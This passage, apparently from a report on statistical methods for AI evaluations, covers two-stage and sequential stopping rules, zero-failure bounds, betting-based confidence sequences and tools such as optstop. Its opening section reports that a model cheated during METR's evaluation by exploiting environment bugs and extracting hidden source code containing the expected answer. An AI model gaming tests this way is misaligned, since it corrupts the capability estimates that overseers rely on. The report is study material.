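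Cheating can matter far more. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In some runs, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The result depended on how it treated those runs:

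| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It would also bias the estimate if the model cheated most often on tasks it could not solve honestly. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. More trials under the same conditions would not resolve this, because the estimates differ in what they count as success. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, but a second batch with a new prompt would be a different test.

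The plan should define invalid trials, specify one way to treat them when reaching the verdict, and limit the number of replacements. Wherever possible, the person who declares a trial invalid should not know its score. The evaluator should log every discarded trial and report how the verdict would change under the other treatments.

### No failures in n trials

When an evaluation produces no failures, the usual standard error is zero, which would imply that the failure rate is known exactly. The correct upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would be improbable. For 95% confidence, it solves

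(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the limit is approximately 3/n. This is about 1% after 300 clean trials and 0.1% after 3,000. For 20 clean trials, the approximation gives 15% and the exact formula gives 13.9%, both below the 17% upper end of the two-sided 95% interval.

When no trial fails, doubling the number of trials halves the upper limit on the failure rate, whereas halving the width of an ordinary confidence interval takes four times as many trials. Very low limits still require many trials, especially if there is a failure. With one failure in n trials, the 95% upper limit is about 4.7/n, so an evaluator who wants to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% needs about 4,750 trials, compared with 3,000 if there are no failures.

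Running the extra 1,750 trials only after a failure creates a two-stage design. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% clears the first stage 5.0% of the time and clears after the extra trials another 2.6% of the time, for a total of 7.6%. The evaluator has to enlarge one or both batches to bring the total back to 5%.

The 3/n limit assumes independent trials. If 3,000 clean trials consist of ten prompts run 300 times each, they provide strong evidence about those ten prompts. But if each prompt either always or never causes a failure, ten clean prompts are compatible with up to 26% of similar prompts causing one.

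Early stopping is also riskier when the event is rare, so Pilditch's software samples more cautiously when the measured success rate is below 1%.

### Escalating many tasks at once

An evaluator can also apply an escalation rule to each task separately, adding repeats only where the first results are mixed. Bulut did this while studying how models reach a solution. He cut off a model's reasoning at various points and had it continue from each point four times. If one, two or three of the four attempts succeeded, the rule required four more. He set the rule in a dated amendment before seeing the results it applied to.

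The rule was needed because four attempts can easily mislead. Bulut treated a success rate of 75% or more as a sign that the model could solve the problem from that point. A model with a true success rate of 50% scores 75% or more about 31% of the time in four attempts, but only about 14% of the time in eight.

The rule applied to 148 cases. After eight attempts at each, Bulut classed 55 as effectively unsolvable (at most two successes) and 38 as solvable (at least six). The other 55 had three to five successes and remained intermediate.

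Because Bulut selected these cases for their mixed first results, the combined rates are biased towards 50%. Suppose the true success rate is 10%. The first four attempts are mixed about 34% of the time, and their average success rate is then 29%. The next four average 10%, so the combined rate is about 20%.

Bulut checked for this by looking only at the second four attempts, which had played no part in the selection:

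| Successes in the second four attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 37 | 37 | 28 | 21 | 25 |

Of the 148 cases, 58% again had one to three successes. If selection alone had produced the mixed results, most cases would have had zero or four. Bulut concluded that intermediate success rates are real, but noted that eight attempts leave wide intervals. For four successes in eight, the exact 95% interval runs from 16% to 84%.

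The result of the check is consistent with true rates far from 50%. If 60% of the cases had a true success rate of 20% and the rest had a rate of 80%, the expected counts in the table would be 36, 38, 23, 27 and 24, very close to what Bulut found. About 48 cases would still have three to five successes in eight. The data therefore rule out a simple split between problems the model always solves and problems it never solves, but they give little information about where the true rates lie between those extremes.

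A rule of this kind also leaves some errors uncorrected. A task with a true success rate of 50% has four successes or four failures in its first four attempts 12.5% of the time, and it then gets no more attempts under the rule.

The extra attempts can also bias the overall score, as the second batch does under the password rule. If every task in a benchmark has a true success rate of 10%, averaging the tasks' final rates gives about 6.7%. The evaluator can avoid this by calculating the overall score from the first four attempts at every task and using the extra attempts only to classify individual tasks.

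## When a second stage is worth its cost

A two-stage design uses fewer trials than a fixed sample when the first batch is enough to reach a conclusion, and often more when a second batch is needed. The average saving depends on how often the first batch is enough, which the evaluator can calculate before starting.

### Expected sample size

The expected sample size is the average number of trials a design uses at a given true rate. For a two-stage design it is

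expected sample size = first batch + second batch × probability of escalation.

Under the rule of 20 trials and then 40, the evaluator runs the second batch only if exactly one of the first 20 trials fails. This happens 16.5% of the time for a model with a 1% failure rate, so testing it takes an average of 20 + 40 × 0.165, or 26.6 trials. The average peaks at 35.1 trials for a 5% failure rate, because exactly one failure in 20 is most likely at that rate, and falls to 30.8 at 10%. A model that fails in 30% of trials nearly always fails at least twice in the first batch, so the average is 20.3.

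The figures of 27 and 35 trials are averages. If the evaluator completes each batch, a single evaluation uses either 20 trials or 60. The average is a good guide for an organisation that tests many models, but an evaluator with only one model to test needs a budget for 60.

### Comparison with a fixed sample of 35

The alternative is to run 35 trials whatever happens and clear the model if at most one fails:

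| | 20, then 40 after one failure | Fixed 35, at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clears at 1% failure rate | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| Clears at 5% | 40.7% | 47.2% |
| Clears at 10% | 12.6% | 12.2% |
| Average trials at 1% | 26.6 | 35 |
| Average trials at 5% | 35.1 | 35 |
| Average trials at 10% | 30.8 | 35 |
| Most trials | 60 | 35 |

The fixed design clears slightly more good models and slightly fewer bad ones. The two-stage rule saves about eight trials on a good model, four on a bad one and none on a model in between. It is worth using only if saving those trials matters more than the small loss of accuracy and the risk of needing 60 trials.

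Even the saving on bad models mostly disappears if trials run one after another and the evaluator stops as soon as the verdict is certain. At a 10% failure rate, the fixed design then averages 18.5 trials and the two-stage rule 17.5. At 1%, the two-stage rule still saves about eight trials, averaging 25.4 compared with 33.7 for the fixed design.

Part of the problem is the choice of 20 and 40 trials. ISO's plan of 26 trials, then 16 more after one failure, has almost the same error rates as a fixed sample of 38 with one failure allowed. It averages 29 trials at a 1% failure rate, 32 at 5% and 29 at 10%, which is six to nine fewer than the fixed sample, and it never uses more than 42. It saves trials because escalation adds 16 rather than 40.

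### Simon's design for 10% against 30%

Two stages do even better when the first batch can be small. Richard Simon, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, worked out two-stage designs for early cancer trials that test whether a drug shrinks enough tumours to deserve further study (*Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials*, 1989). The planner chooses a response rate too low to be interesting, a rate worth pursuing, and limits on the chances of accepting a poor drug and rejecting a good one. A computer then searches for the design that meets those limits with the smallest expected sample size when the drug is poor.

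One of his designs distinguishes a 10% success rate from a 30% one, with at most a 5% chance of accepting a poor drug and a 20% chance of rejecting a good one. An AI evaluator could use it to test whether a model completes a network attack in 30% of attempts or only 10%. The evaluator runs 10 attempts and stops if at most one succeeds. Otherwise, the evaluator runs 19 more and concludes that the model can carry out the attack if at least six of the 29 succeed.

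A weak model with a 10% success rate has at most one success in its first ten attempts 73.6% of the time, in which case testing stops. The two-stage design therefore averages 10 + 19 × 0.264, or 15.0 attempts, for this model. For a capable model with a 30% success rate, the average is 26.2. The smallest fixed sample that meets the same error limits is 25 attempts with six successes required. Compared with that sample, the two-stage design averages ten fewer attempts for the weak model and about one more for the capable one. It also wrongly credits the weak model slightly more often, 4.7% of the time compared with 3.3%.

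Simon's first batch can be small because the only verdict possible at that stage is a negative one. The password rule can clear a model after the first batch, so that batch has to be large enough to support clearance by itself.

The small first batch can miss a capable model. A model with a 30% success rate has at most one success in ten attempts 14.9% of the time, which accounts for about three quarters of the design's misses. *Modified Simon’s minimax and optimal two-stage designs* warns that the chance of stopping a good candidate at the first stage can be undesirably high, especially when the planner allows a 20% miss rate. A drug developer may accept that risk, but when an evaluator is checking for a dangerous ability, a miss gives false reassurance that the model lacks it.

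The evaluator can ask for a lower miss rate. With a 10% limit on both errors, Simon lists two designs for the same pair of success rates:

| Design | Average attempts at 10% success | Most attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 12, then 23 | 19.8 | 35 |
| 16, then 9 | 20.4 | 25 |

The first design needs the fewest attempts on average when the model is weak. The second, the minimax design, has the lowest maximum. Its maximum is ten attempts lower than the first design's, and its average for a weak model is 0.6 higher. Simon recommends minimax designs when the averages are close and patients arrive slowly. At ten patients a year, the first design could take a year longer. The smallest fixed sample for these limits is 25, the same as the minimax design's maximum, so the minimax design saves between four and five attempts on average on a weak model without raising the maximum.

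### Stopping early for success as well

Simon's designs do not let a trial stop early because a drug is working, partly because doctors would want more data on such a drug, so they save few patients when the drug is good. Mander and Thompson (2010), in *Two-stage designs optimal under the alternative hypothesis*, examined a study of the drug pazopanib that used one of Simon's designs for each of four types of soft-tissue cancer. If the observed response rates were the true ones, the study would need an average of 140 patients in total, compared with 144 for fixed sample sizes. A design that could also stop early for success would need about 98.

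One of their designs escalates on the same result as the password rule. It distinguishes a 5% success rate from a 25% one, with each error rate limited to 10%. The evaluator runs 10 trials and stops with a negative verdict if none succeeds or a positive one if at least two do. If exactly one succeeds, the evaluator runs 16 more and requires at least four successes across all 26 for a positive verdict. This takes an average of 15.0 trials at a 5% success rate and 13.0 at 25%, while a fixed design needs 20. Simon's design for the same error limits averages 14.5 trials at 5% and 22.9 at 25%. Adding trials only when the first result is ambiguous saves trials on average for both weak and capable models, but it raises the maximum from 20 to 26.

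Early stopping saves trials, but it also has drawbacks. Wason, Brocklehurst and Yap (2019), in *When to keep it simple*, note that a clinical trial stopped early for success gives less information on side effects and subgroups, and that readers may suspect the result was a random high. In the password test, the 95% interval for the failure rate reaches about 17% after a clean first batch of 20, compared with 10% after a clean fixed sample of 35. An evaluator who also wants to publish a failure rate would therefore have a use for the 15 trials that early stopping saves.

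### The break-even condition

A second stage pays if the trials it saves are worth more than the costs it adds:

c × (N − E) > A + P × (R + D),

where c is the cost of a trial, N is the size of a fixed sample with similar error rates, and E is the expected sample size of the two-stage design. A is the extra cost of planning and auditing the rule. P is the probability of escalation, R is the cost of restarting, and D is the cost of the delay.

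Suppose an agent trial costs $100, the extra planning and audit cost $500, and each escalation costs another $1,000 in restarting and delay. The average saving and the average added cost are then:

| True failure rate | 20 then 40, against fixed 35: saved | Added | 26 then 16, against fixed 38: saved | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $839 | $665 | $876 | $702 |
| 5% | −$9 | $877 | $623 | $861 |
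| 10% | $419 | $770 | $901 | $687 |

The 20-then-40 rule is worth its cost only for good models. The ISO plan is worth its cost for good and bad models, but not for those in between. If a trial cost $10, neither would be worth its cost at any of these failure rates. At a 5% failure rate, the 20-then-40 rule saves no trials, so it wouldn't be worth its cost at any price per trial.

The evaluator doesn't know the true rate, so the calculation depends on a judgement about which rates are likely. Simon concentrated on poor drugs because most new treatments fail and he wanted few patients to receive the poor ones. An evaluator who expects most models to pass a leak test should give more weight to the saving at 1%.

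In *Costs and staffing resource requirements for adaptive clinical trials*, Wilson, Biggs and colleagues (2021) asked seven British trial units to estimate the resources needed for fixed and adaptive versions of five trials. For a trial with one interim look, the median increase in staff time was 3.9%, but the estimates ranged from 2.7% to 27.7%. For a trial that could change its sample size midway, the median increase was 26.5%, mainly because the units budgeted for the longest possible study. The trials were hypothetical, so these figures are forecasts.

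The percentages may be too low for AI evaluations. A clinical trial employs people for years, whereas writing and checking an escalation rule takes about the same effort for 35 evaluation trials as for 3,500. An organisation that applies one rule to many models can spread that effort across them.

### Delay and parallel running

A second stage saves nothing if the later samples are already running when the first results arrive. Wason and colleagues describe a liver cancer trial that planned an interim analysis after 23 patients per group had been followed for 12 months. At two new patients a month, the trial would have enrolled all 70 patients by then, so the team switched to a single-stage design.

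*Evaluating the Impact of Outcome Delay* cites earlier studies of trials with repeated looks at the data, in which an outcome delay longer than half the recruitment period could cancel the whole efficiency gain. In *Impact of Endpoint Delay*, Mukherjee and Wason (2025) found that a long enough delay typically removes more than half of the expected gain in trials that compare several treatments and drop the weak ones. These losses arise because recruitment continues while researchers wait for outcomes. Researchers can pause recruitment instead, but Kunz, Wason and Kieser point out that this may lengthen a trial considerably.

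Pausing is easier for an AI evaluator because no patients are waiting. Its effect on the schedule depends on how many runs can happen at once. Suppose each agent run takes ten hours. With 60 machines, a fixed sample of 35 takes ten hours, and the 20-then-40 rule takes ten or twenty. With ten machines, the fixed sample takes 40 hours. The two-stage rule takes 20 hours if the first batch settles the question and 60 if it doesn't, which averages 26.6 hours for a model with a 1% failure rate. The two-stage rule therefore tends to save time when machines are scarce and take longer when they are plentiful. Any time spent grading the first batch and approving the second is extra.

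### Four kinds of evaluation

A fixed sample is nearly always better for cheap API calls (automated requests to a hosted model) that run in parallel. At one cent per trial, the 20-then-40 rule saves about eight cents on a good model, but running all 60 trials and allowing two failures clears more good models and fewer bad ones.

Two stages are most useful for long agent runs. At $1,000 per run, Simon's first design saves about $10,000 on a model with a 10% success rate and costs about $1,200 extra on one with a 30% rate. The evaluator should randomise the order of the tasks, because a first batch of the shortest or easiest ones would give misleading results. Simon similarly warns that the first few patients in a varied population may not resemble the rest.

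When people grade the outputs, grading often costs more than running the model. The evaluator can generate all 60 outputs at the start, put them in random order and have graders score the first 20. The graders score the other 40 only if the rule requires it. Nobody has to restart the model, and the developer cannot change it between batches. The evaluator still has to wait for the first scores and may have to bring the graders back. The evaluator must not read the other 40 outputs before deciding, and should log them even if nobody grades them.

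A fixed sample is usually better when evaluators have only short access to a model before its release. Under the complete password rule, a model does not clear if the second batch is unfinished. If access ends after the first 20 trials, a model with a 1% failure rate has only an 81.8% chance of clearing, compared with 95.2% under a fixed sample of 35. An evaluator who plans two stages therefore has to reserve enough time for the maximum number of trials. After that, running all of them may cost little more, unless each one is expensive. If two stages are still necessary, a minimax design reduces the time to reserve.

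### The extra sample that two looks require

When an evaluator compares two models and looks at the results twice, the stricter thresholds reduce the chance of detecting a real difference. Restoring that chance requires a larger maximum sample. For two evenly spaced looks at 90% power, Lakens gives an increase of 10% with Pocock's thresholds and practically nothing with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds.

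In Miller's example, the evaluator wants to detect a 3-point difference between two models. Raising the power from 80% to 90% increases the number of questions from 969 to about 1,300. With two looks, the requirements are approximately:

| | One test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most questions | 1,300 | 1,430 | 1,310 |
| Average if the difference is 3 points | 1,300 | 1,010 | 1,100 |
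| Average if the models are equal | 1,300 | 1,410 | 1,300 |

Pocock's thresholds save the most questions when the models really differ. When the models are equal, an evaluation with these thresholds uses more questions than a single test, because it almost always continues to the end.

If the evaluator only wants to know whether a new model is better than an old one, a rule for giving up early reduces the average number of questions used when the models are equal. With O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, also stopping at the first look if the new model is not ahead lowers that average from 1,300 to about 980. A new model that really is 3 points better has only about a 1% chance of not being ahead at the first look, so the loss of power is small.

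More looks raise the maximum sample size further under Pocock's method. With three looks, the increase is about 15%, according to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, while the O'Brien–Fleming increase stays below 2%. Papers on tools that check the data many times report substantial savings, but Simon notes that two stages often capture much of what a fully sequential design would save. In the experience of Wason and colleagues, more than two interim looks are rarely worth the extra work in a clinical trial, unless the trial is very long or adds new treatments along the way. An AI evaluation needs less of that work when software scores each sample and applies the stopping rule automatically.

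| Circumstance | Design it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trials cost cents and can all run at once | Fixed sample | A larger sample costs less than planning and auditing a second stage |
| The main purpose is to estimate a rate | Fixed sample | Early stopping leaves a wider interval |
| Access may end before a second batch could finish | Fixed sample | An unfinished batch leaves the model uncleared |
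| Each run is expensive and few can run at once | Two stages | Stopping after the first batch saves money and time |
| People grade outputs that the evaluator can store | Two stages | The second batch needs grading only after an ambiguous first result |
| One rule will apply to many models, most of them clearly good or bad | Two stages | Few models escalate, and the planning cost is shared |
| Runs are expensive, and software scores each one as it finishes | Many looks | Each look costs almost nothing and may save a run |
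| The difference between two models could be very large or very small | Many looks | A large difference can end the evaluation early without limiting the maximum sample |

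## Rules with many looks

When software scores each trial as it finishes, an evaluator can check the results hundreds of times at almost no cost. Three families of rules allow this. They differ in what the evaluator must fix beforehand and in what they guarantee:

| Family | Fixed in advance | When sampling can stop | What the rule controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential tests | Number of looks, thresholds and maximum sample | At a scheduled look | The chance of a false positive over all scheduled looks |
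| Confidence sequences and e-values | The claim, the error rate and the method of calculation | After any trial, for any reason | The chance of ever making an error |
| Precision rules | The target width and the method of calculation | When the interval is narrow enough | The width of the interval, but not always how often it contains the true rate |

### Scheduling more than two looks

Pocock's method works for any number of looks, but more looks require a higher threshold. The threshold is about 2.18 for two looks, 2.41 for five, 2.56 for ten and 2.67 for twenty. With ten looks, O'Brien–Fleming thresholds fall from 6.6 at the first look to 2.09 at the last.

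In 1983 the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets made the schedule more flexible. Under their method, the evaluator fixes a spending function, which states how much of the 5% error the test may use by each point in the planned sample. A function that imitates Pocock's thresholds lets the test use 3.1 of the 5 percentage points by halfway. If a look planned for halfway happens a little later, software recalculates the threshold. The evaluator must still fix the maximum sample and must not use the results to decide when to look.

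### Spreading the error over all sample sizes

A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true rate. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary interval's coverage, meaning how often it contains the true rate, holds only for a number of trials chosen in advance and may fail if the decision to stop depends on the data.

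Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a simple construction. The chance that at least one interval in a series is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of being wrong. So if δ is the total error allowed, the interval after n trials can have an error of

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

These errors add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin on either side of the average of

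√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n).

After 100 trials with δ = 5%, δₙ is about 0.000003 and the margin is √(13.4/200), or 25.9 points. The ordinary margin is much smaller:

| Trials | Ordinary 95% margin at a 50% success rate | Hoeffding margin for one planned sample size | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±13.6 | ±25.9 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±4.3 | ±9.5 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±1.4 | ±3.4 |

An evaluator using this sequence needs about 930 trials to get a margin as narrow as the ordinary one after 100. Much of the difference comes from the sequence's crude construction. The schedule allocates 61% of the allowed error probability to the first trial, when no useful conclusion is possible. Hoeffding's inequality also does not account for how much the scores vary, so the margin is the same for a model that almost never fails as for one that fails half the time.

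### Betting against the null

A more efficient method treats the evaluation as a series of bets. In the password test, the claim to refute, called the null hypothesis, is that the model leaks in at least 10% of trials. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit. Each clean trial multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.1 and each leak multiplies it by 0.1, the same factors as in the Bayesian comparison of a 1% leak rate with a 10% rate. The bet is fair if the true rate is 10%, and the gambler loses on average if it is higher.

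Ville's inequality states that wealth from such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Imagine 1,000 gamblers who each start with 1 unit and quit on reaching 20. Their total wealth cannot grow beyond 1,000 units on average, so on average at most 50 of them can end up with 20 units. The evaluator can therefore check after every trial and clear the model when the wealth reaches 20, with a false-clearance rate of at most 5%.

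Statisticians call the wealth at a given moment an e-value, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The running wealth is an e-process if this limit on the average holds under every stopping rule.

Like the Bayesian odds, the wealth takes at least 32 clean trials to reach 20. One leak delays this to trial 57, and two leaks delay it to trial 82. The one-sided form of the Hoeffding sequence takes 850 clean trials to rule out a 10% leak rate. In experiments on explanations of how neural networks work, Asiaee found that betting cut the trials needed to reach a conclusion by a factor of 10 to 30.

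Frequent looks do not necessarily save many trials compared with a good two-stage design. Suppose the evaluator sets a maximum of 82 trials and gives up at the third leak, when the wealth can no longer reach 20 in time. The plan of 32 trials, then 40 more after one or two failures, has similar error rates. If both evaluators stop once the verdict is certain, the results are:

| | 32, then 40 | Bet checked after every trial |
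|---|---|---|
| Clears at 1% leak rate | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Clears at 10% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Average trials at 1% | 42.4 | 40.3 |
| Average trials at 5% | 44.3 | 43.7 |
| Average trials at 10% | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Most trials | 72 | 82 |

The advantage of betting is that the evaluator can change the maximum number of trials. An evaluator who reaches trial 82 with three leaks can continue, and the false-clearance rate will still be at most 5%. Extending the two-stage plan in the same way would invalidate its error rate.

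The evaluator must choose each stake before seeing the trial it applies to. A poor choice can prevent correct clearances, but it does not cause false ones. The bet above suits a model with a 1% leak rate. If the rate is 5%, the wealth tends to shrink even though the model is below the 10% threshold. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) hedge against this by dividing the initial wealth among five gamblers, who stake between 3% and 50% of their money each time.

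To turn bets into a confidence sequence, the evaluator bets separately against every possible rate and keeps each rate for which the wealth has never reached 20.

Tests with many looks often end without strong evidence of a difference. *Deadline-Valid Replay* compared ways of using a language model under a time limit, such as giving one quick answer or sampling several. The best method varied between tasks and deadlines, but the largest final e-value in any comparison was 3.675, which is weak evidence. An ordinary leaderboard would still have ranked one method first in each case. However, a low e-value is not evidence that two methods are equally good.

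### Stopping when the interval is narrow

An evaluator who wants an estimate rather than a verdict can use a precision rule and stop sampling when the interval reaches a target width. The rule applies whether or not the evaluator likes the result, which removes the most obvious source of bias.

It does not remove all bias from pass/fail data, because the interval is narrower when the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 trials, stops if the ordinary margin is below 5 points, and otherwise runs 100 more. If the true failure rate is 10%, the margin is that narrow only when at most 6 of the first 100 trials fail, which happens about 12% of the time. The evaluation then ends on a lucky batch. Over many evaluations, the reported rate averages 9.7%, and the 95% interval misses the true rate 9.5% of the time. With a fixed sample of 200 it would miss 7.3% of the time.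 (The ordinary formula is only approximate, so it misses more than 5% even then.)

A precision rule may also be unnecessary. For independent pass/fail trials, the number needed for a margin m at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²,

which is largest when the true rate p is 50%. An evaluator who wants a margin of 2.5 points can therefore plan 1,537 trials without knowing the rate. A precision rule can save at most about 1 − 4p(1 − p) of that plan. That is nothing at a rate of 50%, 36% at 80%, and 81% at 95%.

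### The savings in IBM's study

Arviv and colleagues at IBM used Pocock's method to test several stopping rules on leaderboard data from 206 vision-language models. The full benchmark had 14,400 examples from six datasets.

Stopping when the margin reached 2.5 points took 20% of the benchmark's examples. A margin of 3 points took about 15%, 2 points about 30%, and 1.5 points about half. Going from 8,000 examples to all 14,400 narrowed the interval only slightly, from 2.9 points wide to 2.7. One reason is that every dataset counts equally in the overall score, so the small, variable datasets limit the precision however many examples the large ones contribute.

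The 80% saving is relative to running the whole benchmark. A fixed sample of 260 random examples from each dataset, 1,560 in total, would have saved 89% and given an ordinary margin of at most 2.5 points on the overall score. The adaptive rule used about 2,900 examples, partly because its intervals must allow for repeated looks at the data. An evaluator who only wants a 2.5-point margin on the overall score would therefore do better with a fixed sample.

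Adaptive stopping is more useful when the required sample size depends on something the evaluator cannot know beforehand. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the examples. Pairs closer than 1.2 points typically needed the full benchmark. In another test, the evaluator discarded models that scored below 60 and measured the rest to within 2 points. Measuring every model that precisely took 50% of all the examples, but discarding 86 weak models early reduced this to 30%.

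Arviv and colleagues also compared their adaptive method with a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. The adaptive method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for the fixed sample, but it could use up to 14,400 examples on a difficult pair. They acknowledge that their fixed-sample test is more powerful for the same number of examples. A fairer comparison would have given the fixed-sample test as many examples as the adaptive method used on average.

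*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) used a stricter baseline. For a test that chooses informative questions for each model, it compared stopping adaptively with asking a fixed number of questions chosen the same way. Adaptive stopping used 32% fewer questions and cost 42% less.

### The savings from optstop

Optstop, the UK AI Security Institute's tool for precision rules, calculates Bayesian intervals both for the repeats of each task and for a group of tasks, such as one model's results on one benchmark. By default it stops when a 97% interval is less than 5 points wide. It can also stop before reaching that width if the interval is barely narrowing.

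Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks with 10 repeats, or 2,000 planned trials. The evaluator ran them all while optstop recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping then would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. The early estimates differed from those from all the trials by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

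These savings also depend on the baseline. Running each of the 200 tasks once would have saved 90% of the trials. For continuous scores, optstop saved between 93% and 97%, stopping after 54 to 142 trials, so it left some tasks unused. For pass/fail scores, it saved between 59% and 84%. At the experiment's lowest pass rate, about 5%, a fixed sample of about 360 independent trials would give a 97% margin of 2.5 points and save 82%. But an evaluator would have to guess the pass rate to plan such a small sample, and optstop does not need that guess. AISI acknowledges that optstop may save less when the original plan calls for fewer trials, but notes that avoiding even a few can matter when each is long and expensive.

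A run of failures soon produces a narrow interval near zero, so when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. This safeguard has a large effect even in a much simpler statistical model than optstop's, with a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely. In that simpler model, 68 consecutive failures would be enough to stop without the safeguard, and an AI that succeeds 1% of the time fails that often in a row about half the time. With the safeguard, it would take 348 consecutive failures, which happens to such an AI only 3% of the time.

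The nine-setting experiment never triggered the safeguard, because no pass rate was below 1%. Pilditch tested it separately. The safeguard does nothing for a model whose estimated success rate is 2% or 3%, so an evaluator looking for a rare but dangerous ability should consider raising the 1% threshold.

### The objection about coverage

*CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods that repeatedly update an interval and use it to decide when to stop do not generally keep their stated coverage. Its example is Cer-Eval, an earlier method that groups similar benchmark questions and stops when the interval is narrow. In a simulation designed to expose the problem, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time. Zhaorun Chen and Bo Li worked on both Cer-Eval and *CELEUS*.

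This result does not show that every precision rule fails so badly. Cer-Eval uses the same data to choose its groups and to calculate its intervals, which its proof does not allow for. The simulation did not separate the effect of this reuse from the effect of repeated looks. *CELEUS* also did not test optstop or IBM's method, and IBM's method corrects for its scheduled looks.

To isolate the effect of repeated looks, Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and calculated a range of possible ranks for each model at 200 looks. Two standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one wrong range at some look in 30% and 51% of runs. With only one look, at a planned time, the same methods were wrong in less than 4% of runs.

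Pilditch reports a shortfall in coverage and attributes it to a different cause, limited data. In simulations of optstop's statistical model for pass/fail scores, intervals with a nominal 94% coverage contained the true value about 80% of the time. Pilditch stresses that optstop guarantees the interval's width, not its coverage. Pilditch also acknowledges that the Bayesian argument that stopping rules do not matter applies only in part, because the prior for individual tasks depends on the data. An evaluator can use optstop to decide when an estimate has settled, but should not treat its interval as a 97% guarantee when deciding whether a model is below a safety threshold.

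### What CELEUS offers

CELEUS replaces the ordinary confidence interval with a confidence sequence built from bets. It starts with a fixed pool of questions, and a smaller AI model predicts how well the tested model did on each one. CELEUS is more likely to select questions where the prediction seems unreliable. After someone grades the selected answer, it uses the prediction's error to correct the overall estimate. It divides each error by the question's chance of selection so that the uneven selection doesn't bias the estimate.

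In the same simulation, CELEUS's intervals missed the true value 2.1% of the time. On three real benchmarks, it needed 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than a plain betting method to reach an interval 5 points wide. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, it needed 3,242 graded answers, while the betting method needed 8,144.

CELEUS needed between 3,156 and 5,840 graded answers on the three benchmarks, while an ordinary interval of the same width needs at most 1,537 if the evaluator fixes the sample in advance. CELEUS reduces the number of extra answers needed to allow stopping at any time, but it still requires two to four times as many answers as a fixed sample. In return, its guarantee does not rely on the normal approximation.

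CELEUS also reduces only the amount of grading, because it needs the tested model's answers to the whole pool before it starts. It could help when people grade the answers, but not when running the model is the main cost. Hsu and Shekhar tried several methods of choosing questions based on the records of earlier models and found that picking questions at random sometimes worked better.

### Rankings that allow repeated looks

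A leaderboard makes claims about many pairs of models at once, so an interval for each model is not enough. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* introduced SERPANT, a method for leaderboards based on people's votes between two answers. SERPANT runs a separate bet for each claim that one model is better than another, and uses earlier votes to choose which models to compare next.

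According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT divides the permitted error equally among all these claims. Ten models give 90 claims, since either model in a pair could be the better one. At an overall error rate of 5%, the wealth for each claim must reach 90/0.05, or 1,800, instead of the 20 needed for a single claim. The chance of ever making a false claim about the ranking is then at most 5%.

Khosravi and Huo's own method is for models that answer the same questions. It also bets on every pair, but it uses the results to eliminate whole rankings. If a ranking places model A above model B but B is better, the bet on B will grow and count against that ranking. The method averages all the bets that should fail if the ranking is correct, and eliminates the ranking when the average reaches 20. It then reports only what all the remaining rankings have in common. In the simulation with six equal models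 and 200 looks, it made an error in 1.6% of runs.

On real data, the method left much of the ranking unconfirmed halfway through a benchmark. By that point, it had confirmed the order of 50% of the pairs among the top twenty models on MMLU and almost none on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

Evaluators can use fewer samples if they have a narrower question. To decide which of 395 models belonged in the top three on MMLU, the method needed 6.2% of the full evaluation. Most of those models were far from the top three, so their evaluations could stop early. When only the twenty best models were included, the method needed 31%.

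The evaluator must fix the list of models and the error rate beforehand and randomize the question order with a recorded seed. The method does not cover models that join later or questions chosen in response to earlier results. At an early planned look, fixed-sample methods confirm more of the ranking than this method does.

### Audits that search for failures

Some auditors choose each test in response to earlier failures. Because these auditors look where failures seem likely, their results can't estimate the average failure rate. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) ask what such an audit can establish, and test two claims at the same time.

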